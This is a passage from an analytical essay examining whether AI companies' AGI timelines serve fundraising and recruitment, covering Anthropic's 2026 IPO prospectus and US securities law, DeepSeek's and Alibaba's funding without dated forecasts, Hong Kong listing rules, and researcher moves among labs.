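OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from an early AGI, while Microsoft would lose money. In February 2025, under the older terms, Satya Nadella complained that companies declaring their own AGI milestones were engaged in "benchmark hacking". He may well have believed it, but Microsoft also stood to lose from such a declaration.

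In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They dropped the AGI clause two months later, in an amendment of April 27. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the wording Willison quotes. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but without exclusivity. The Decoder also concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Calendar years had replaced AGI throughout the deal, presumably because the companies could plan around 2030 but not around a panel's verdict.

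OpenAI no longer had payments to Microsoft to escape when Altman promised an internal AGI by the end of 2026 and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. If those statements had a financial motive, the most obvious candidate is OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Anthropic went public first. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for buyers of its shares. In November, it sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, according to its pricing and closing notices (both 2026). The sale raised roughly $92 billion before fees.

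The best-known passages of the prospectus make bold claims about what AI will do but give no timetable. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's belief that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases, but none of the passages he quotes gives a year. In January, however, Amodei had written that powerful AI could be one or two years away.

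The contrast is sharper on recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus makes this the core of the business plan, calls it "closing the loop", and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, a hostile newsletter piece, quotes the passage closest to a statement about timing, which warns that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. Yet in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

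These statements are compatible, since Clark can think the event likely by 2028 and still doubt that anyone at Anthropic would recognize it on the day. But Clark's forecast gets a 4 on the precision scale and the warning gets a 0. Anthropic did not need to print a date for investors to know one, because they could easily combine Clark's public forecast with the prospectus's explanation of why it mattered to the business.

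The prospectus is more direct about revenue and less optimistic than Amodei's tenfold curve. Parekh notes that Anthropic told investors to expect growth to slow, possibly by a lot.

### The law on predictions

American securities law gives a company good reason to be careful with dates when it raises money. A prediction about a company's future is a forward-looking statement, and investors who lose money may sue if it misled them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 blocks many of these suits through a safe harbor for companies that identify a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

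Congress left initial public offerings out of the safe harbor. The usual explanation is that a newly listed company has no history with public investors, so they cannot judge how reliable its forecasts are. The safe harbor also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Anthropic did not file them before it listed.

The Securities Act of 1933 adds to the company's legal risk because it lets buyers sue over a materially misleading statement in a registration statement without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone. An honest forecast does not become misleading just because it fails, and courts give some weight to warnings even in a public offering. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion.

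Suppose a company wrote in its prospectus, "We expect to have powerful AI by the end of 2027." If the AI hadn't arrived by 2028 and the shares had fallen, the investors' lawyers would ask to see the company's orders for compute. Those orders might show that it had been planning for 2029. The company could explain, as Amodei did to Patel, that it had bought cautiously because a mistake would be fatal. That is a good explanation, but the company should have included it in the prospectus beside the date.

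The law also limits what a company can say while it prepares to list. Anthropic's June 1 announcement of its confidential filing (2026) was a few sentences long and cited Rule 135, which lets a company give only basic facts about a planned offering. Another rule lets a private company keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers during this period, but it does not cover forecasts.

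The company continued to make public statements, however. On June 4 Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned in a blog post that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as Fortune (2026) reported. The warning gives no latest date, so it gets a 1, whereas Clark's forecast four weeks earlier had named a year. Lawyers may have taken the year out, or Clark and Favaro may have written the post in a different style, and one pair of statements isn't enough to tell which.

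Now that Anthropic is a public company, the safe harbor can cover its new predictions. If Amodei gives a date on a call with investors in 2027 and includes the proper warnings, the company will have more protection from their lawsuits than it had in October 2026.

OpenAI has yet to go through this. In June, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that OpenAI's own registration statement would probably be public by the time Anthropic set its price. By late October, according to Parekh, people expected OpenAI to list in 2027. If so, Altman's deadline for an internal AGI will pass before the listing. The safe harbor covers only statements about the future, so it would not protect a claim in the prospectus that OpenAI already had AGI. To make that claim, OpenAI would have to define the term in a document that share buyers could sue over, a stricter test than any it has faced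 so far.

### The charge that dates are sales talk

The suspicion that AI leaders name near dates to raise money rests largely on timing. Altman wrote of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was trying to raise more than $6 billion. Clark gave his forecast for 2028 in the same month that Anthropic raised $65 billion, and the company warned about self-improvement three days after it filed to go public. A Miami Herald reporter saw a pattern because Anthropic had also scaled up its most powerful model a day after the filing.

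Timing is weak evidence here because these companies are almost always raising money. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh. Almost anything its founders said in those months was close in time to a funding round.

One reply is that the beliefs are older than the fundraising. DeepMind's founders had a twenty-year plan for AGI in 2010, before most investors took the idea seriously. Amodei told Patel that he has held the same basic hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote an internal document arguing that raw compute, data and a few other ingredients matter much more than clever techniques. In 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, he thought there was about an even chance that it would work.

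This makes it unlikely that he invented the belief for investors. It is weaker evidence that he chose the date without them in mind. The 2017 hypothesis had no date, as far as his account shows, and by the time he wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, Anthropic had been raising money for years. DeepMind's founders also needed investors in 2010, and a founder can sincerely hold a belief while noticing that it appeals to them.

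Amodei's later dates are also ambiguous evidence. His hunch in February 2026 was no closer than his forecast of January 2025, whereas a salesman might be expected to bring the date closer before selling shares. But a date that stays one to three years away is convenient for raising money, because it is close enough to interest investors and can't be checked before they buy.

Defenders also point out that near dates frighten investors. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors, including the risk that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. But a prospectus is poor evidence of candor, because leaving out a serious risk invites lawsuits. The June blog post is better evidence. No rule required it,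 and Fortune described it as urging an industrywide pause in AI development, which could have slowed Anthropic's growth just before it listed.

Critics answer that a warning about a product's power also advertises it. They have a point, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus and tried to make the document sound as much as possible like a normal company's filing. If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it would have had reason to emphasize the danger there.

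The argument that investors are responding to revenue rather than forecasts is strongest for 2026 and weakest for earlier years. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors in 2023 had little to go on except a forecast of what the technology would become, while those in 2026 could look at sales. Fast growth also counts in favor of the founders' general view, since a company that had oversold its technology would have struggled to sell so much of it, but it isn't evidence of whether powerful AI will come in 2027 or 2031.

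### Do investors pay for the date?

Most of what investors visibly reacted to in 2026 was financial. On the eve of the October filing, The Information listed what the prospectus had to cover. The list, which Parekh repeats, included the path to profit, payments to partners, the sources of revenue, how the governance works and when insiders could sell, but not the arrival of powerful AI. Patel mentioned in February that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. In the figures Parekh gives, its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, came in the second quarter of 2026.

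Anthropic's valuation also seems to have followed its revenue. When news of the slower third quarter came out, the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4%. Mowshowitz thought the fall was small because traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period. Parekh reports that some investors were by then discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from earlier talk of $2 trillion. Amodei had not announced a later date for powerful AI that could explain the change.

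A rough calculation supports this. The funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, said the prospectus would have to justify that price. The valuations under discussion in October were 22 to 25 times annualized third-quarter revenue. So the price rose by hundreds of billions of dollars while its ratio to revenue changed fairly little.

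Comparing companies also suggests, though less clearly, that dates alone do not attract money. OpenAI's leaders have named at least as many dates as Anthropic's. Yet in June, Fortune (2026) described the competition for Anthropic's privately traded shares as "rabid" and reported speculation that an earlier Anthropic listing could reduce demand for shares in OpenAI, its less profitable rival.

Dates may still matter to investors. A buyer who pays more than 20 times annual revenue is paying mostly for what the company might earn later, and may well have powerful AI in mind. The founders' dates could have raised that multiple early on and then held it steady, in which case comparing May with October would not show their effect. Dates may also have mattered much more in private meetings in 2023, when there was little revenue to discuss.

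Daily trading in Anthropic's shares, which began on November 19, allows a better test. If Amodei moved his forecast for powerful AI back by two years on a day without financial news, the change in share price would indicate how much investors cared about the forecast. Even then, they might be reacting to what the new forecast implied about Anthropic's unreleased models, which he has seen.

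## How Chinese companies raise money without a date

DeepSeek's first round with outside investors closed in June 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion. The investors asked Liang Wenfeng about timing, but he did not say when he expected AGI. Alibaba has committed much more money to AI, also without naming a year. Both companies could avoid giving a date partly because a large share of the money came from the founder or an existing business, and partly because the sums were small by American standards.

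### Who paid for DeepSeek

Liang was the largest investor in DeepSeek's funding round. He put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, and the deal valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), including the new money, according to Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The amounts below come from Yang (2026), *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, a short Chinese item that relays foreign press reports. The last column gives the stake each amount would buy at Jiang's valuation.

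| Investor | Main business | Billion yuan | Approximate stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | 20 | 5% |
| Tencent | Social media and games | 10 | 2.5% |
| CATL | Batteries | 5 | 1.25% |
| JD.com | E-commerce | 3 | 0.75% |
| NetEase | Games | 3 | 0.75% |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital | 3 | 0.75% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | State investment | 1 | 0.25% |

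Outsiders therefore paid around 30 billion yuan for about 7.5% of DeepSeek, and nearly all of them got no vote. The state fund invested directly and received voting rights. The others put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and they get financial information and priority in later rounds. Nobody can sell for five years. DeepSeek also checked who was behind the investment funds, to keep out people it didn't want.

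At the meeting in May, Liang explained why DeepSeek has to make money by saying that "the government won't give me a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. A state fund did put a billion yuan into the same round, though in exchange for a stake rather than as a subsidy.

Because of the five-year lock-up, investors can't sell until the middle of 2031, so they have little reason to care whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2030, though a delay until 2036 would matter. In the text on Gelonghui, Liang says that AI will produce many companies worth a trillion and that DeepSeek will be one of them. He doesn't name a currency, but a trillion yuan would be 2.5 times the valuation at which the investors bought in. They had a good financial reason to ask Liang about timing, because they would earn about 20% a year if DeepSeek reached that value in five years but less than 10% if it took ten, before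 any dilution from new shares.

### What Liang offered instead

The investors asked about timing three times, and Liang answered by giving his order of stages and talking about how difficult the research is. ChinaTalk described him as asking investors to bet on his team's clarity of thought.

Liang also offered them a stable team, which he called DeepSeek's only core interest. The round itself helped keep the team stable, because employees now held options worth a lot of money, and he thought this had removed much of the risk of losing them. Part of the purpose of raising money was therefore to put a price on employees' shares, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

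It is hard to believe his assurance that setbacks would delay the team by a year at most if it stayed together. He had compared research on continual learning to a lucky dip, and if nobody knows how to solve a problem, he can't know that it will delay them by only a year. The claim makes more sense for setbacks that money and effort can fix, such as a failed training run or a late delivery of chips.

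His fallback was a business selling access to DeepSeek's models through an API, which lets other companies' software use them. He thought annual revenue of several hundred million dollars was quite possible if he could get more chips, and that about $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. He said the company had no sales staff or customer service for the API and needed only a few people to maintain it. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put everything into this business, and he thought that would be enough to support a listed company.

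The API business would not be enough to support the price the investors paid. With $1 billion of revenue, DeepSeek's valuation would be 59 times its sales, and with $300 million it would be nearly 200 times. Anthropic's valuation in May was about 21 times its annualized revenue, which was also growing very fast. The API business makes it less likely that DeepSeek's investors lose everything, but to justify most of the $59 billion valuation, DeepSeek still has to build AGI, or at least much better models, and the investors have no delivery date for either.

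Liang openly did little commercial planning. He said a full turn towards business was still very distant, and any product plan from the previous three years would have been a waste of time. Six months earlier, people discussing how to make money from AI would have talked about advertising and e-commerce, and he thought the field had moved too fast for such plans to be useful. Given that view, it would have been a little odd for him to predict a year for AGI.

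Liang also argued, unusually, that a company could lose by being too greedy. If AI came to account for a tenth or a fifth of the economy, he said, a company that tried to take 5% of GDP for itself would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose in turn to one that wanted 0.1%, until some company asked for too little to survive. He thought OpenAI had been too greedy in this way. For investors, the argument meant that DeepSeek would deliberately limit its profits, but that the market was so large that a small share would still make them rich. As in the rest of his pitch, Liang described how large the returns might be but didn't say when they would come.

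### What a closed meeting can show

Liang's silence about a date behind closed doors suggests that he had none he believed in, or saw no advantage in giving one. In public, a Chinese founder might not name a year because a missed date is embarrassing and a bold one may attract attention from officials in Beijing or Washington, but those worries should matter less in private.

Fear of a leak is probably not why Liang kept quiet about 2030. Many investors attended the meeting, and the host had to ask them not to record it or pass on numbers. Yet according to the leaked text, Liang told them that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, as ChinaTalk translates it, which is a much more dangerous subject than AGI timelines.

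The text is still unconfirmed, and missing words are harder to check than words that appear in it. Some outside evidence supports its general picture. In June, a month before the leak, a source told Jiang that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI at an online meeting in May and had said that DeepSeek had no interest in anything that didn't make its models more intelligent. Fan and Li also mention separate Bloomberg reporting that DeepSeek's managers told investors they would put research ahead of early sales. None of this proves that Liang gave no year. The fact that people kept asking is better evidence, because if he had given a date early in the meeting and the transcription software had missed it, the later questions would probably have referred to it.

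Even if the text is accurate, it doesn't show that investors are indifferent to dates. Liang was supplying 40% of the money and had more willing investors than he needed. He told them he had chosen them carefully for their shared interests and lack of hostility. One investor said that investing was a way to express support for DeepSeek's mission, which suggests that some of them had already decided. A founder in that position can decline to answer a question and still close the round, while one with three months of cash left might have to name a year. Yang Zhilin did name one in early 2024, when Moonshot was a new and much weaker company, though he was talking to a journalist.

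### After the leak

The leak in July let every potential investor in DeepSeek's next round read Liang's answers. DeepSeek was already seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money, and some investors expected to sign within days. Fan and Li's sources said DeepSeek suspended the deal partly because Liang was frustrated with online reports of his remarks. ChinaTalk added that he had reportedly delayed plans to list the company's shares.

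The pause was short. By late August, DeepSeek was close to raising about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion, according to *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026), China Money Network's summary of other outlets' reports. CATL was among the existing investors putting in more money. *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the company completed a round of about $15 billion in October, one of the largest in Chinese history, after raising its target twice. That is about ten times the minimum it had sought in July.

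The leak seems to have delayed DeepSeek by a few weeks, and the delay came from Liang's side. Investors could now read that he had no date for AGI, depended on Nvidia's chips and thought Chinese models were well behind American ones, and they still offered him more money at a higher price. Their offer is better evidence than the May meeting, because by October the new investors had had plenty of time to study his answers and decline to invest.

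In October, investors also had the prospect of a listing, which the first investors lacked. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, says that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible listing in Shanghai early in 2027. A listing gives investors a market price and, once any lock-up ends, a way to sell. The listing date may matter more to many of them than the date of AGI. They may have put up with Liang's reticence because they expected a profitable listing, so the larger round doesn't show that they liked his reticence.

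### Buying whatever chips are for sale

Amodei has to time his orders for computing power to a forecast, but Liang told his investors that he would simply buy as many chips as he could find at a reasonable price, without planning how fast to spend. He hoped to spend all 50 billion yuan in six months but doubted that he could, and said that DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it spent even 20 billion in 2026.

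Liang would buy every chip he could get whether he expected AGI in 2028 or 2035, because he thought that chips would pay for themselves by serving customers. DeepSeek set its API prices so that a machine earned back its cost in about ten months, while money in the bank earned around 2% a year. A machine that lasts five years, as Liang assumed Nvidia's chips would, earns back its cost six times over, which is probably where the "sixfold" profit he mentioned comes from.

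The rule's weakness is that chips without customers earn nothing back, and Liang also said that demand would eventually limit business revenue. Chips that DeepSeek uses for research don't earn anything directly either. But DeepSeek was so short of chips in May that it was unlikely to buy too many soon. Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000. Even the entire 50 billion yuan would not have paid for a model of that size.

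DeepSeek's first funding round was less than 1% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing power. Anthropic needs a forecast to justify commitments that large, but DeepSeek could point to the customers it already had.

DeepSeek may not be able to keep raising money without a forecast. China Money Network mentions a second-hand report that the company plans to add about one gigawatt of computing capacity. By Amodei's estimate, a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so DeepSeek's second round would pay for twelve to eighteen months of it, though costs in China may differ. If DeepSeek grows that much, its investors will have to ask what revenue will pay for the third and fourth years, and Liang will find it harder to answer without forecasting what his models will be able to do by then.

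### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

A large budget doesn't always require a date for AGI. In his Apsara speech of September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI inevitable but didn't say when it would arrive. He promised to spend more than the planned 380 billion yuan, which was already more than seven times the size of DeepSeek's first round. Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose about 9% that day, to their highest level in almost four years.

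Investors had several pieces of news to react to besides the talk of superintelligence. Alibaba announced a partnership with Nvidia on software for robots and other physical AI. It also released a new flagship model, Qwen3-Max, and said it would open data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Wu's promise of extra spending also implied that customers wanted more computing than Alibaba could supply. Investors could learn more about the next few years' profits from any of these than from an undated claim about superintelligence.

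The timing of earlier events helps a little to separate these effects. Alibaba had announced the 380 billion yuan plan in February 2025, seven months before the speech, so Wu did not need the three stages to launch it. Days before that announcement, he had told analysts that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective and that the company would spend more on AI and cloud infrastructure over the next three years than it had in the past ten. The shares jumped, but Alibaba had also just reported better results than analysts expected. When it published the spending figure on February 24, its American shares fell by about 10%. Investors were also reacting to a memorandum from President Trump on tighter limits on investment between the United States and China, so the fall is weak evidence of what they thought of the plan.

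About two weeks before the speech, Alibaba also raised $3.2 billion by selling convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares. It planned to use about 80% of the proceeds for cloud infrastructure. The buyers had not yet heard Wu's account of the road to superintelligence, and they accepted an interest rate of zero because they hoped the shares would rise.

A cleaner test would compare the share price minute by minute with the times of the speech and the Nvidia announcement. Without that, one can conclude only that Wu's vision did not deter investors. It may have helped them see the spending as part of a strategy, which would be useful to a company that many of them still thought of as an online shop.

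When Wu defended the spending to analysts in November 2025, he said the 380 billion yuan might be too little and that AI computing would probably stay in short supply for the next three years. This three-year forecast of demand helps Alibaba justify its spending to investors, roughly as a date for powerful AI does for Anthropic. Alibaba can also survive being wrong, because its shopping business will keep making money even if the data centers don't.

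### Hong Kong's rules

The startups Zhipu and MiniMax have no such business behind them. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and under the rules there a company has little reason to put a date for AGI in its prospectus.

A company that wants to list in Hong Kong can choose whether to include a profit forecast. If it does, it has to state its main assumptions, and its accountants and the bank sponsoring the listing have to report on the forecast. A statement counts as a profit forecast even if it only implies a level of future profit. "We expect AGI by 2030" would probably not count, but adding "and will be profitable within a year of it" might well make it a forecast. The accountants would then have to examine the assumption about when AGI will arrive, which they don't know how to check.

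A date for AGI carries legal risk even when it is not a profit forecast. Directors can be liable to investors for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. Hong Kong's securities law also covers forecasts, including any that the speaker made without reasonable care or knew the facts did not justify. Unlike the United States, Hong Kong has no general safe harbor for forward-looking statements. But it also has no American-style class actions, so a company there is less likely to face a large shareholder lawsuit.

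The American safe harbor would not have protected a date in Anthropic's prospectus either, and the prospectus's best-known passages gave none. Lawyers in both markets would advise against including a date, so its absence from a Hong Kong prospectus would be poor evidence that Chinese companies are more cautious than American ones.

A startup listing in Hong Kong doesn't have to say when AGI will arrive, but some technology companies have to tell investors when they expect to reach a revenue target. MiniMax listed under the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies, in the category for those with less than HK$250 million (about $32 million) in annual revenue. It was just short of that level in 2024, with about $30.5 million. The exchange expects companies in this category to show a credible path to HK$250 million, including how long it will take and what might prevent it.

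Moonshot has stayed private. In a letter to staff at the end of 2025, which Chinese media published, Yang Zhilin wrote that the company had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list. It had just raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. He described a future listing as a way to speed up AGI, to use when the time was right, and set Moonshot the goal of overtaking Anthropic and other leading companies. Investors can measure progress toward that goal without Yang committing to a year for AGI, though reaching it depends partly on how fast Anthropic improves.

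### Do Chinese investors want revenue sooner?

In DeepSeek's first funding round, Tencent, CATL, JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital gave up their votes and agreed to hold their stakes for five years, although the founder told them he wasn't trying to maximize the company's income. Investors in a hurry for revenue would not normally accept those terms. The round is a strong counterexample to the explanation, often given for the missing dates, that Chinese investors care about revenue and have little patience for distant visions.

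They may have had other reasons to accept. Tencent runs DeepSeek's open models in its own products, so it benefits when they improve, even if DeepSeek earns nothing from it. A battery maker such as CATL might hope to supply data centers. Such reasons are least likely to explain IDG Capital's decision, because venture capital firms usually invest only for the financial return. IDG put 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek and had led Moonshot's round at the end of 2025.

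Some investors did worry about money. One asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders, and he responded with the API fallback. But according to ChinaTalk, investors asked most about training models on Chinese chips. A date for AGI would mean little if DeepSeek could not get the chips needed to meet it.

Market prices don't support the stereotype either. In mid-June, Jiang put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion, Moonshot's valuation at $30 billion and MiniMax's market value at $17.7 billion. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan (about $45 million). Even if that had grown twentyfold by June, Zhipu's market value would have been about 100 times its revenue, several times Anthropic's multiple. A shortage of shares to trade may partly explain the price, since large investors who buy before a Hong Kong listing can't sell for the first six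 months. Foreigners can also buy shares there, but whoever was buying at that price was not insisting on revenue soon.

It is harder to tell whether these investors would pay more for a company whose leader gave a date, because so few Chinese leaders have given one. The closest test is Zhipu, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, had played down the chance of full superintelligence by 2030 before the company listed. Investors who knew his view still valued Zhipu more highly than DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

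## How dates and long horizons attract researchers

Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. If Demis Hassabis is right that AGI will come in 2030, give or take a year, other people will probably have built it by then. A near date therefore gives a researcher a reason to join an AI lab now.

An undated goal instead attracts researchers by giving them time to follow an idea that may not work. A two-year project that fails uses up two-thirds of the remaining time if AGI is three years away, but only a fifth if it is ten years away.

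Most of the evidence that dates or long horizons attract researchers is testimony from leaders who were recruiting and employees who had just changed jobs. Nearly all of them also had money at stake.

### Joining and leaving because time is short

In July 2023, OpenAI used a deadline to recruit researchers for a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and encouraged machine-learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on safety.

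In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say the date was wrong, and he soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. The deadline made the shortage more serious, because a year without enough chips was a quarter of the four-year program.

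Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier. He thought there was about an even chance of AGI by 2027 and no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when it came. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. His case makes it unusually easy to distinguish the influence of his forecast from that of money, because the money gave him a reason not to break with the company. It also shows a risk for employers, since people who expect AGI within three years have less reason to wait for a company to improve.

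Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, wrote in her 2024 essay *My Last Five Years of Work* that the next three years might be her last years of work. So at least one person close to Amodei was planning her life around a near date. But the essay is about what people will do when AI takes over their work, and it doesn't show that the date attracted her to Anthropic.

### Meta's offers in 2025

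In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and began hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta aimed to reach the frontier in the next year or so. In July he wrote publicly that the rest of the decade would probably be the "decisive period" for the technology.

Zuckerberg also offered money. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after Zuckerberg met him in person. Zuckerberg expected superintelligence at the same time when he made both offers, so his timeline can't explain why Deitke changed his mind. The meeting might have persuaded him, but the doubled pay is a simpler explanation.

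Computing power was another attraction. Zuckerberg told The Information that recruits wanted to manage as few people and have as many chips as possible. But at least two of Meta's new researchers went back to OpenAI within weeks, according to Wired. Meta and OpenAI both expected superintelligence soon, so a near date gave these researchers little reason to prefer one company to the other.

Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, and that he would not match individual offers because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues. He credited the company's mission for their loyalty. They also owned shares in a company that investors valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion fourteen months later, almost sixteen times as much before dilution. Nobody could have been sure of that rise in July 2025, but anyone who believed Amodei's dates had reason to expect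 a large one. The same belief about timing supports staying for the mission and staying for the money, so it is hard to learn which mattered more by asking employees.

### Being behind at DeepMind

In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) spoke to three current DeepMind employees and a former one for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They blamed the departures on aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in a laboratory about to go public.

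None of the employees she quotes mentions a year for AGI. People who moved to Anthropic that summer may well have cared more about the date of its stock market listing, which came in November. Believing that AGI was near could still have made the frustration worse, because Google would have less time to catch up, but this is an inference.

The testimony is clearer about the harm urgency does. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of a feeling of having to catch up, and said that people burn out under constant pressure. Google had paid some staff large bonuses to stay, but employees said this was not enough. It had also missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, which hurt morale within months. A missed date for AGI might disappoint people more, but few such dates have passed, so there is hardly any evidence.

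Some people left for reasons unrelated to timing. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to found a company with three colleagues. 凤凰网, citing Wired, reports that he left because anyone who wants fundamental change in a big company has to overcome a lot of inertia.

### DeepSeek's free half

On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, DeepSeek describes its approach as answering "the essential question with long-termism". In the leaked text of the May 2026 meeting, Liang Wenfeng told investors that AGI was a bigger vision than serving customers and so held more good people together. He said DeepSeek had no performance targets and had not even written the vision down. As evidence that his staff cared about more than income, he recalled that many of them cheered in the company chat when he cut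 a model's price by three quarters.

He said assigned work, such as each person's part in releasing a new model, should take up no more than half of a researcher's time. In the other half, researchers could explore whatever they thought important, as long as DeepSeek had the computing power to support it. His reasons for avoiding overtime were that research needs a relaxed environment and that a company that turns down most projects has less to do. He also thinks people can rarely do good work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired researchers make poor decisions that waste computing power, according to 凤凰网.

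The best example of what this freedom can produce is an older one, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, and it uses a lot of memory. In the 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that a young researcher had studied how the attention mechanism was evolving and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. The new design needed only 5–13% of the memory of the usual one.

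A laboratory that expected AGI within two years could also have backed that project, since it took only months. Continual learning makes a stronger case for a long horizon. If research on it depends on luck, as Liang thinks, it makes sense to let many people try their own ideas. But DeepSeek has not solved continual learning either, and Liang was describing his working practices to people about to invest in the team.

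### Who left, and what changed

In 2024 Liang said that top researchers came to DeepSeek because it worked on the hardest problems, and that many of them cared more about research than money. Several prominent researchers left over the following two years. The table gives the moves from DeepSeek that 凤凰网 lists and the best-known departure from Alibaba.

| Researcher | Left | Date | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
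| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | November 2025 | Head of Xiaomi's AI laboratory |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Late 2025 | Tencent's model team |
| Ruan Chong | DeepSeek | January 2026 | Chief scientist of a self-driving company |
| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | April 2026 | One of the leaders of ByteDance's work on agents |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba | March 2026 | His own company |

*ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) reports that Guo's total pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on what his options are worth. The article cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which relied on unnamed sources. An offer that large could tempt even a researcher who is interested in long-term research.

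Most people stayed at DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) found that the company marked 10 of the nearly 300 research and engineering authors on its V4 report, about 3%, as having left. That count leaves out anyone who left before contributing to V4. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, counted DeepSeek's authors independently and found that their number grew from 223 to 356 in a year, while the group credited on every paper it studied held steady at 31. This stable core fits what Liang had told investors, that if the oldest and most important employees stayed, others would rarely leave. But authorship is an imperfect sign of employment, since the V4 report credits ten people who had left.

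DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, helps to separate the effect of the long horizon on retention from the effect of money. Employees had left before the round, even though DeepSeek already had its AGI goal and the free half of the week. After the round put a price on employees' options, news of departures became rare, 凤凰网 reported in November. This fits Liang's view that the options had reduced the risk of people leaving.

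Even before the round closed, others saw it as a way to keep staff. The Financial Times, as relayed by Fortune (2026), reported that DeepSeek needed to persuade researchers to stay and was not short of cash. An industry insider quoted in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors May Be to Retain Top Talent* (Liu, 2026) thought the round was meant to price the options and let staff cash them in, but that it came "too late". That now looks too pessimistic. An employee with a 0.05% stake in a company worth 500 billion yuan would hold 250 million yuan on paper, or two and a half years of Guo's reported pay.

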